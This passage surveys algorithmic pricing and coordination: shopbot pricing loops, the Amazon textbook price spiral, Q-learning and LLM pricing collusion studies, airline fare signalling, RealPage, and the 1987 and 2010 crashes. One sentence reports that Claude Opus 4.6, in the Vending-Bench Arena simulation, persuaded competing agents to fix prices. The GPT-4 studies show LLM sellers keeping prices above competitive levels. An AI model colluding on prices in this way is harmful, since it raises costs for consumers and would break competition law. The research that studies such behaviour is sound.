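Kephart and colleagues estimated the load that frequent repricing could place on shopbots. To reprice a million books a day, Amazon would need a million price comparisons. At 20 seconds each, a shopbot would be handling more than 200 of Amazon's requests at any moment. If a dozen booksellers each repriced a million books every ten minutes, the requests would exceed a billion a day. The shopbot would earn nothing from this traffic, since pricing agents neither read advertisements nor buy books. The group proposed charging a fraction of a cent for each comparison, so that sellers would request one only when it was worth the price.

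A seller could avoid constant repricing by setting a price only when a customer asked for one, as Books.com did. But if Borders copied the idea, Books.com would ask Borders for its price, Borders would first ask Books.com, and neither would ever answer. Kephart and colleagues suggested replacing such loops with an auction in which sellers bid the price down and the lowest bidder must sell.

Sellers did become able to buy speed. In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown (2021) described a service that responded to rivals' price changes within 90 seconds for $249 a month, or hourly for $79. They feared that differences in speed would raise prices for everyone. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if a fast rival will undercut it almost at once, so it may not cut its price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) presents a theoretical model in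 which simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. The IBM group's myopic sellers could not anticipate rivals' responses in this way. When one of them became faster, their total profit hardly changed, and the extra speed mainly shifted profit from the slow sellers to the fast one.

### A biology book for $23 million

A real pricing loop appeared on Amazon in April 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen was looking for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Digital Trends' *Why did Amazon charge $23,698,655.93 for a textbook?* reports that Amazon listed 15 used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones starting at $1,730,045.91.

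Eisen watched the two new copies and worked out the rules behind their prices, which The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011) reports. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One full round therefore multiplied the price by

$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268,$$

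a rise of almost 27 per cent a day. At that rate a book goes from about $135 to more than $23 million in 51 days. This one peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was down to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed, as quoted in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one from another seller to fill an order, so it added a margin. The fault lay in combining the rules, because the price grows without limit when the product of the two multipliers is above 1 and shrinks towards zero when it is below 1.

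A price cap in either program would have stopped the climb. Correcting the price by hand did not prevent another rise because the rules were still running. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April.

The Amazon loop differs from the one that Kephart and colleagues foresaw, which never produces a price. It also could not have happened among their myopic sellers, which account for demand and never charge more than 0.5, whereas the two Amazon programs based their prices only on each other's. Nobody is known to have paid the price, and used copies of the book were available for under $40, so the case is better evidence of how easily such loops form than of the damage they do.

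### What the model leaves out

The five simulated sellers offer identical goods, with the same reputation and delivery times, to buyers who care only about price. The sellers never run out of stock, whereas a real shop with ten copies left has little reason to cut its price to win 65 per cent of the market. No seller goes bankrupt when prices are low, no new seller enters the market when prices are high, and no buyer waits for the lowest price of the price war.

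The model also fixes how buyers shop, and its results depend on the quarter of buyers who check only one price. Without them, sellers would have no captive customers, and competition would drive profits to zero. *Shopbot Economics* instead let buyers choose how many prices to check based on the cost of each check. Under some cost structures, the market never settled because buyers kept changing how much they searched as prices changed.

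*Agentic markets* describes current AI systems that search for products and complete purchases on a user's behalf. These systems could reduce the number of buyers who check only one price, but in the Microsoft-led marketplace simulation, LLM assistants usually accepted the first proposal they received.

The IBM group dropped the assumption of identical goods in some later models. In one, brokers bought news articles and resold them by category. When some categories were more popular than others, myopic brokers left their own specialities to compete for the most profitable one. Readers who preferred other subjects then got nothing, and readers as a whole were often worse off even though prices had fallen in the popular categories. Less capable brokers, which considered only a few changes at a time, mostly close to what they already offered, could stay in separate specialities for long periods.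 The trial-step sellers had likewise avoided price wars for longer than more capable agents.

Data from online shops partly supports IBM's findings. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who began using repricing tools cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and that market prices fell by about 10 per cent. The companies behind the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that its rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals did follow, and prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent.

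The resulting cycles look like those of the IBM simulations, but prices rise for a different reason. A myopic seller raises its price only when undercutting is no longer profitable, whereas a resetting seller raises its price to get the others to raise theirs. Such cycles were relatively rare, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

### Language models in a price war

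In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) put LLM agents into a harsher simulated market, in which two sellers offer the same product and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. They used two main kinds of agent. A full-record agent chose one price each period after reading the raw history, including its rival's prices. A summary agent saw a digest of its own results every 25 periods and chose how often to use each possible price until the next digest.

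The summary agent competed with four conventional learning programs over 2,000 periods and earned 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit, mostly by undercutting them. Such programs experiment widely at first and can need between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle in markets without an LLM. The agent took their customers while they were still experimenting. Its quick adaptation gave it an advantage similar to the one the IBM group's fast seller gained by moving quickly.

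Full-record agents could also exploit a predictable rival. Against a program that always undercut the last price, one of them used the price cycle to take most of the profit, whereas the IBM group's Q-learner had earned only slightly more than its myopic rival. In a single run, another full-record agent played a program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without a sale. The agent matched the program's price from the third period on. Because a tie splits the buyers, the program made a sale at every tie and raised its price again, and both reached the highest permitted price in period 21. But a different program, which used the visible prices to work out what every alternative would have earned, priced just below the full-record agent and took 71 per cent of the profit.

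Bichler and colleagues also paired a full-record agent with a summary agent that updated every period and could not see its rival's price. The full-record agent held a high price, and the summary agent learned to sell just below it. Occasionally the full-record agent cut its price to win some customers, or returned to the maximum. Prices kept moving, but both could stay above cost, whereas in an IBM price war they fell almost to the sellers' cost before each jump.

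Two summary agents drove prices down to nearly the lowest level possible, while two full-record agents kept prices high. To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the full-record agent at a time, in a related market where the products differed slightly. Making the agent choose a spread of prices instead of a single one had little effect. Hiding the rival's price or replacing the raw history with a summary lowered prices much more, although results varied widely from run to run. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the setting that determines whether two sellers enter a price war.

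## Learning agents that keep prices high without an agreement

IBM's Q-learning sellers kept prices close to the cartel level although they exchanged nothing but prices. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows them to watch and respond to each other's prices. An agreement is hard to distinguish from these responses when a posted price also works as a message. In 1992 the US government accused eight airlines of fixing fares with such messages.

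### Airlines and their fare database

The airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected their fares and sent them every weekday to all the airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. People, rather than learning agents, made the pricing decisions and communicated through the software. The airlines' computers only sorted the fare changes into daily reports.

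The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) explains how the alleged negotiations worked. An airline could file a fare with a "first ticket date", the day the fare would go on sale. An airline that wanted to raise fares on certain routes could, for example, file the higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away. Its rivals could file the same fares, propose different ones, or add routes on which they wanted an increase in return. The airlines could keep postponing the date until all of them had filed the same fares. They withdrew the cheaper fares only then, so no airline lost passengers while they negotiated.

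The airlines could also bargain over discounts. If A offered a cheap fare on a route that mattered to B, B could file a similar fare on one of A's most profitable routes, set to expire within days. B attached a distinctive footnote code, which travel agents could not see, to show that the two fares were connected. The Department read this as an offer by B to remove its discount if A removed the original one. Other airlines could also tell from the code that B was punishing A and not starting a wider fare war.

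No court tested these allegations at trial. The government alleged that the scheme cost passengers up to $500 million in higher fares from 1988 to 1992, according to the Deseret News' *Airlines to settle price fixing charges*. American Airlines' general counsel told the Roanoke Times that the practices were lawful and had benefited travellers. Passengers also sued, and the judge who approved the settlement doubted that they would have won, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported.

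United and USAir settled in 1992, and the other six airlines and ATP followed in 1994 without admitting anything. The terms in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) barred the airlines for ten years from filing fares that were not yet on sale, linking fares with codes, or filing a fare solely to communicate their plans. With limited exceptions, they could announce a fare's end date only if they advertised that date to the public. Each airline could still consider its rivals' public fares when it set its own.

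The settlement exposed airlines to penalties for signalling but did not end suspicion that they were still doing it. American later paid $3 million for breaking its terms, according to View from the Wing's *More on Signaling and Anti-Trust*. It had published stricter advance-purchase rules that applied only to future travel dates, which let it see how rivals responded before it risked losing passengers. The Justice Department raised the issue again when it went to court to block JetBlue's purchase of Spirit. Air Freight News reports that government lawyers described airlines "flashing" fares, or changing them in the shared system and quickly reversing the change.

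### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Learning agents may not need such signals to keep prices high. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market with two Q-learning sellers that were given no information about demand or each other. In each period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices at the same time, then each observed both prices and its own profit. Their products differed slightly, so the seller with the higher price still kept some customers.

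Each seller remembered only the last pair of prices, of which there were 225. For each pair, it kept an estimate of the long-run value of each of its 15 possible next prices, which makes 3,375 estimates. After every period it updated one of them:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(\pi + \delta\,Q_{\text{next}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit just earned, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the highest estimate for the new situation, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the weight on future profits. In the main experiment $\alpha$ was 0.15 and $\delta$ was 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.0, $\pi$ is 0.30 and $Q_{\text{next}}$ is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 4.94), or about 5.04.

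The sellers chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their estimates. The chance of a random price was still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods but fell to about 2 per cent after a million.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a share of the extra profit that a cartel would earn:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the sellers' average profit once their behaviour has settled. In the competitive equilibrium, each seller charges about 1.47 and earns $\pi^N = 0.223$. In a perfect cartel, each charges about 1.93 and earns $\pi^M = 0.338$. Over 1,000 runs, the average $\Delta$ was 85 per cent, which corresponds to a profit of 0.320. The table shows how $\Delta$ changed with the market.

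| Market | Average share of the extra cartel profit |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two sellers, large random changes in demand | 70% |
| A seller that enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Two sellers that care little about the future ($\delta$ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row matters most for interpreting the results. Sellers that gave little weight to future profit, and so had no reason to avoid retaliation, priced almost competitively. So did sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate.

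### Punishment and forgiveness

Economists count high prices as collusion only when the sellers' strategies reward keeping prices high and punish cutting them. Otherwise the sellers may have failed to notice that a lower price would earn more.

To test whether the sellers punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In the next period, the other seller cut its own price by about 13 per cent, for example from a shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54. The first seller also charged a low price in that period, although it was free to return to its earlier price at once. Both then raised their prices step by step, and the punishment was usually over within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first seller's total discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more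 than 95 per cent of cases.

The sellers never learned to punish a price cut permanently, although many theories of collusion assume this strategy. This was because each seller occasionally cut its price at random while learning. With permanent punishment, one random cut would have ended the high prices until another random change restored them.

Calvano and colleagues added to the IBM group's results with evidence that Q-learning sellers can learn to retaliate against price cuts, which gives each seller a reason not to cut its price.

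### A million periods of learning

With moderate settings, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If prices change once an hour, that is 97 years.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argued that this delay makes the extra profit worthless to the sellers. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, a seller's profits after period 165 add at most 0.1 per cent to the total value of its profits. During those 165 periods, it almost always chooses its price at random. It still earns more than the competitive profit because most of the 15 permitted prices are above the competitive price. Two sellers that choose at random from this list earn 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 under competition. If the list were centred on the competitive price, they would earn 0.172 each.

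This is a strong objection to Q-learning as a business tool, but weaker evidence that software can't collude, because other methods learn faster and a firm can train its software before using it. Calvano and colleagues tested prior training by giving each trained seller a new partner. The share of cartel profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, which suggests that each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. The sellers then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), other researchers found that collusion broke down when they moved trained sellers into a new market.

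In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a faster method in the same kind of market. Q-learning treats prices such as 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated options, so it has to learn about each one separately. Frick's sellers used neural networks, which also adjusted their estimates for nearby prices. They could settle on high prices within 50,000 periods, which is less than six years at one price an hour. In 36 per cent of the simulations, the sellers had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a price cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a per cent.

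Frick's result removes most of the delay, but six years is still a long time in a market where costs, products and competitors change. None of these changed in Frick's market, so it remains doubtful whether such sellers would cope with a real one.

### Collusion or poor exploration

Another objection is that the sellers may keep prices high because they have not tried enough alternatives. Suppose a seller tests a lower price when its rival happens to be charging very little. The test earns little profit, so the seller lowers its estimate for that price and may never try it again under better conditions. Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive results to this kind of imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) presents a theory in which sellers that stop experimenting stay at whatever prices they have reached.

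Changing how the sellers learn can eliminate the high prices. When John Asker and colleagues let each seller calculate what every possible price would have earned in the last period, and update its estimates for all of them at once, prices became competitive. A seller with this information soon discovers that undercutting its rivals raises its short-run profit.

Den Boer and colleagues also questioned the forced price cut as a test, showing that two sellers can appear to punish and forgive without being in equilibrium. Suppose sellers A and B each have a high and a low price, and both charge the low price only if A alone charged it in the previous period. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. But if B cuts its price, A does not react, so B could undercut A for ever. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations with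 two prices, both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time after learning, but only about 43 per cent of runs ended with a pair of strategies that punished price cuts and formed an equilibrium.

Besides examining the pattern of prices, Calvano and colleagues had also calculated each seller's best reply to the other's final strategy. In about half of the runs, both sellers were playing a best reply, and across all runs the average seller gave up only 0.2 per cent of its possible profit. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accepted that learning sellers sometimes reach high prices in markets where collusion is impossible, and tried to separate these cases from genuine collusion. The evidence supports both explanations, and which one applies depends on how the program explores.

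Customers pay the same high price whether sellers punish price cuts or have overlooked a profitable one, as Asker and colleagues pointed out. But the difference affects how long high prices last. A seller that has overlooked a profitable price cut will lose its customers to the first competitor that finds it, whereas punishment gives competitors a reason not to cut prices.

A further weakness is that both sellers ran the same program with the same settings and started at the same time. Den Boer and colleagues found that a simple alternative rule outperformed Q-learning, so a firm would have little reason to choose Q-learning. In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, they argue that such close synchronisation would suggest an explicit cartel agreement. This argument is weaker for bought software, because competitors may well use the same program without any agreement if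 only a few suppliers sell a good one.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that banning programs that punish competitors would not be enough to prevent high prices. In the paper's model, one seller, the leader, first commits to a "no-regret" learning program, which over a long period earns nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned. A second seller, the follower, then looks for a pricing policy that does well against that program. The follower can use a policy that ignores the leader's prices completely, so it cannot contain a threat.

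An example shows how this works. Suppose buyers will pay up to 1, production costs nothing and the cheaper seller gets every customer. The follower draws each price at random, so that the chance of the leader winning the customer at a price of $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{e\,p} \quad \text{for } p \text{ between } 1/e \approx 0.37 \text{ and } 1.$$

The leader's expected revenue, $p$ times this chance, is 0.37 at every price in the range. The follower can therefore make prices just below 1 the most profitable for the leader by changing the odds very slightly, and the leader learns to charge nearly 1. The follower undercuts it 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

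The leader has no reason to cut its price, because it would sell more often but earn no more. The follower could take more customers by always undercutting, but the leader would then learn to charge less. Each seller pursues its own revenue, and neither could earn much more with a different policy. This suggests that high prices need not come from punishment or a mistake.

The result depends on the leader keeping its program while the follower adapts to it. When both sellers used some common kinds of no-regret program, prices became competitive. The proof covers two sellers and a fixed number of buyers, so it does not show how often the problem occurs in real markets.

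### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from Stephanie Assad and colleagues, who studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in a station's pricing, such as more frequent changes and faster responses to competitors.

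A station might adopt the software because its market is already changing, which would distort a simple comparison of margins before and after adoption. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption across each station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, because a decision made at a brand's headquarters is less likely to reflect one station's local conditions.

Frick recounts that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had both adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one had. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station forecast demand or cut costs, since a single adopter should then have gained as well.

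Margins rose gradually over about two years, which is consistent with the programs learning, but petrol retailers in another study took a similar time to coordinate when people set the prices, so we cannot identify the cause from the timing alone. The researchers could not inspect the programs, and managers may have adjusted the settings as they gained experience, or competing stations may have bought software from the same supplier. The study is good evidence that widespread adoption raised prices, but weaker evidence that the programs taught themselves to collude.

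### Language models that run shops

Language models can keep prices high without hundreds of thousands of periods of practice, because they already learned about price wars in training. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in a simulated market much like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each agent read the recent prices and profits and its own earlier notes. The agents could not message each other, but within 300 periods they reached prices well above the competitive level.

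Small differences in the prompt had a large effect on prices. Both prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more, and agents given that prompt set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. The agents often wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war, and when the researchers changed the plans to include more of this concern, the agents chose higher prices. A company could therefore cause high prices with an ordinary business instruction and leave no evidence of intent.

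Models that can communicate may collude openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a contest run by Andon Labs, language models operate competing vending machines in a simulation and can email one another. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, persuaded its competitors to charge the same prices for some products. People who made such an arrangement would be breaking competition law, and the emails would be the evidence. The GPT-4 sellers sent each other no such messages, so the law is harder to apply to them.

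### Traders that learn to hold back

Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets, where programs can complete millions of trades in days. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value. Without communicating, the traders learned to hold back from trading heavily on it. This let each of them profit for longer, because heavy trading by all of them would have made the price quickly reflect what they knew.

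The trading agents learned to avoid heavy trading in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, the agents could tell from a large price movement that somebody had traded too heavily, and they responded by trading heavily themselves for a while, much as Calvano's sellers punished each other. When there was a lot of random trading, they could not detect heavy trading by others. Their own heavy trades sometimes lost a great deal through bad luck, and they then stopped trying them, even though such trades would have been profitable on average.

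Dou and colleagues called the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. Both raised the traders' profits at the expense of other investors and made prices less informative. Their simulation produced both genuine collusion and poor exploration, and suggests that the amount of noise in a market can determine which occurs.

Their newer work concerns agents that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback" investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The traders can buy first, let the rising price attract these investors, and then sell to them at the higher price. Central banks have raised related concerns about trading programs that learn to profit from instability.

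### The law on pricing software

Courts have interpreted the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, to require an agreement between competitors. Two firms that separately install learning programs and use only public prices have not obviously made one. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) points out that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit collusion, which such programs do not need in order to keep prices high. European law also requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and allows a firm to adapt independently to its competitors.

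Shared pricing software is easier to challenge because the firms sign contracts with the same supplier and may give it confidential data. In August 2024, the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, which it used to recommend higher rents. Like ATP, RealPage stood between competitors and passed on information that the public could not see, but its software also recommended prices.

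A settlement that the Justice Department announced in November 2025 bars RealPage from using competing landlords' private data to recommend current rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement still allows landlords to use pricing software that relies on public information.

Using the same pricing software as a competitor is not enough to prove an antitrust violation. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software. The plaintiffs did not allege that the hotels had shared confidential information with one another through it. Some states have passed stricter laws. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms to use a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to pressure others into accepting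 the algorithm's prices. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents between landlords.

Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities could obtain firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which nobody can do with a human manager. A forced price cut could be one such test, although den Boer and colleagues showed that the results can mislead. In their 2026 paper, they saw no reason yet for authorities to be very suspicious of pricing programs, except where firms use them to carry out an agreement or program them to collude.

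Other researchers have proposed checking a seller's records to see whether it could have earned more by replacing one of its usual prices with another throughout the period. If neither of two sellers could have, their average price must be competitive. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed that both sellers have to pass this test. In their model, an auditor who examined only the leader could find nothing wrong, even while customers paid close to the monopoly price.

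## Automated selling in the crashes of 1987 and 2010

Pricing programs can keep prices high by responding to one another. Programs that sell when prices fall can push them lower still, and the best-known examples are the crashes of 19 October 1987 and 6 May 2010. In 1987 a formula calculated how much to sell, but people usually decided when to place the orders. By 2010 programs placed the orders themselves and traded with one another in fractions of a second.

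### A rule that sells after prices fall

Portfolio insurance was a formula that pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses. It moved money out of shares as prices fell and back in as prices rose. stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, written by a member of the official inquiry's staff, explains that the formula imitated a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. The imitation was supposed to cost less than a real option.

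In a simple version, a fund chooses a floor for its total value and holds shares worth three times the difference between its current value and the floor. A fund worth $100 million with a floor of $80 million would hold $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10 per cent, the fund is worth $94 million, which is $14 million above the floor. The rule now allows only $42 million in shares, but the fund still has $54 million, so it sells $12 million, a fifth of the value of its original holding. Another 10 per cent fall makes it sell a further $8.4 million.

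One such fund can sell without moving the market. By October 1987, however, these formulas covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. If all those funds sold a fifth of their shares after a 10 per cent fall, they would sell at least $12 billion. Their sales would lower prices again, and the formulas would require more sales.

Let $\kappa$ be the further fall that this selling causes for each 1 per cent that prices have already fallen. An initial fall of $\Delta$ then grows to

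$$\Delta + \kappa\Delta + \kappa^2\Delta + \dots = \frac{\Delta}{1-\kappa}.$$

An initial fall of 5 per cent becomes 10 per cent if $\kappa$ is 0.5, and 25 per cent if $\kappa$ is 0.8. If $\kappa$ is 1 or above, the fall continues until other investors start buying. Each fund planned as though it could always sell near the latest price, much as Wellman's shippers ignored their own effect on congestion. Nobody knows the value of $\kappa$ in October 1987, and the later dispute was largely about its size.

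### October 1987

US share prices fell by about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which the banker Nicholas Brady chaired, estimated that the formulas called for at least $12 billion of sales by then, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion. Other investors knew that more sales were coming, which gave them a reason to sell first.

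On Monday the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 per cent. Three portfolio insurers sold almost $2 billion of shares, out of just under $21 billion sold on the New York Stock Exchange. Portfolio insurers also sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares, which was over 40 per cent of futures volume excluding the exchange's own floor traders. A futures contract fixes the price of a later purchase or sale, and a contract on a share index lets a fund cut its exposure to the whole market in one trade. One fund sold 13 batches of almost $100 million each. Even so, the funds sold much less than their formulas required.

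The selling reached the stock exchange through index arbitrage. When futures became cheaper than the shares they represented, arbitrageurs bought the futures and sold the shares. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), the Brady panel concluded that portfolio insurance had worsened the crash both directly and indirectly.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC 1988), the US futures regulator, doubted that this downward spiral explained the crash. It argued that the theory depended on assumptions that might not match how people actually traded, and that at most it described a brief realignment of futures and share prices that followed from the market's fall and did not cause it. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the funds sold their futures, held its own inquiry, and the *Final Report* (1988) attributed part of the gap between futures and share prices to trading delays and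 slow reporting. An index that still contains old prices for some shares looks too high, so futures can seem to lead the market down when they are only more up to date.

Two further facts count against portfolio insurance as the main cause. Portfolio insurers sold about $6 billion that Monday, in a stock market worth around $3 trillion. The economist Richard Roll compared 23 countries and found that stocks fell further in most of them than in the United States that October, although portfolio insurance was mainly American.

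Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, one of portfolio insurance's inventors, showed in a theoretical model how fairly small sales could cause a crash. Investors who cannot tell that a formula is behind the selling may assume that the sellers have bad news, and so refuse to buy.

Commentators compared the conflicting studies to *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. Joseph Grundfest, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), circulated a bibliography of them, *October 19* (1988). The worldwide fall is strong evidence that portfolio insurance did not start the crash. Its sales were so large and concentrated that they probably made the US market fall faster, but none of the studies could establish by how much.

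### Trading halts in the 1990s

The Brady panel recommended "circuit-breaker mechanisms", such as price limits and coordinated trading halts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). From October 1988, the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below its previous close, and for two hours if it fell 400. Futures exchanges agreed to stop trading as well, so that sellers could not move from one market to the other.

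A second rule, introduced in 1990, slowed index arbitrage but let other program trading continue. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points, arbitrageurs could sell a share only if its price had just risen. After a 50-point gain, they could buy only if the price had just fallen.

Because both rules used fixed numbers of points, they became stricter as the Dow rose. Fifty points was nearly 2 per cent of the index in 1990 but about 0.6 per cent in 1998, when the limit on arbitrage applied on most trading days. The exchange shortened the halts in 1996 and raised their thresholds to 350 and 550 points in 1997.

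The halts took effect on only one day in the decade, 27 October 1997. The Dow fell 350 points by mid-afternoon and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 25 minutes of the reopening, the loss reached 550 points and the exchange closed early. The Dow had lost about 7 per cent, less than a third of the 1987 fall, and the market recovered more than half of the loss the next day. In 1998 the exchange replaced the point thresholds with falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

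### Thirty minutes on 6 May 2010

None of those halts applied on 6 May 2010. The Dow fell a little over 9 per cent from its previous close, and after 2:30 pm even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading.

Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of a mistyped order or hacking. The final report, published that September and available through the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, traced the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm on May 6, waiting buy orders for the E-Mini had fallen from about $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

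A mutual fund company then started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program's target was 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. The table shows the sequence in New York time. The fast traders in the table are high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds.

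| Time | Events in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | Fast traders and other buyers absorb the sales, and fast traders build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
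| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon begins to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |

The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could take more sales. But when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without new money from buyers who want to keep them.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose other people trade $B$ contracts a minute, the program sells 9 per cent of the total volume $V$, and each contract it sells changes hands $k$ more times. Volume then settles where

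$$V = B + 0.09(1+k)V, \quad\text{so}\quad V = \frac{B}{1-0.09(1+k)}.$$

With $B$ at 10,000 and no reselling, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute and needs 76 minutes to sell 75,000. If each contract changes hands five more times, volume rises to about 21,700 a minute and the program finishes in roughly half the time. Above about ten resales, volume and selling would drive each other up without limit.

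The real program finished in about 20 minutes. The same fund had earlier made a sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and that sale took more than five hours.

The five-second pause came from a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. It stops trading when customers' automatic sell orders are about to trigger one another and push the price past a set limit. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and credited it with the rally that followed. Prices did begin to recover at once, but it is impossible to tell from one event whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

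A second collapse followed in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so fast. Some sell orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers had posted to meet a formal duty and never expected to trade at. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60 per cent away from prices a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:00 pm most shares were trading near their earlier prices.

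### What the trading records showed

Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and colleagues studied records that identified the account on each side of every E-Mini trade. Of more than 15,000 accounts active that day, they classed 16 as high-frequency traders. These accounts traded heavily, but their holdings peaked at about 3,300 contracts, less than 5 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell, so they could only pass the fund's sales on rather than absorb them.

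Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders had behaved much the same way on the three previous days, buying contracts from sellers and soon reselling them. On those days other buyers took the contracts, but on 6 May there were too few buyers. The researchers concluded that the fast traders had not started the crash but had made it worse. This was the same kind of coordination failure as in the earlier cases, because a trading rule that was harmless in a normal market made the fall steeper when many programs used it and buyers were scarce.

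The official account has critics. CME Group told regulators that its markets "functioned properly", and put the day's volume at 5.7 million contracts. The fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of that total, and it sold more than half of them after the price had started to recover. The data firm Nanex examined the fund's trades and argued that its program had mostly posted offers and waited for buyers, which puts less pressure on prices than selling to whoever is bidding. Even in the 13 minutes before the pause, the fund accounted for less than half of long-term sellers' net sales (35,000 of at least 80,000 contracts).

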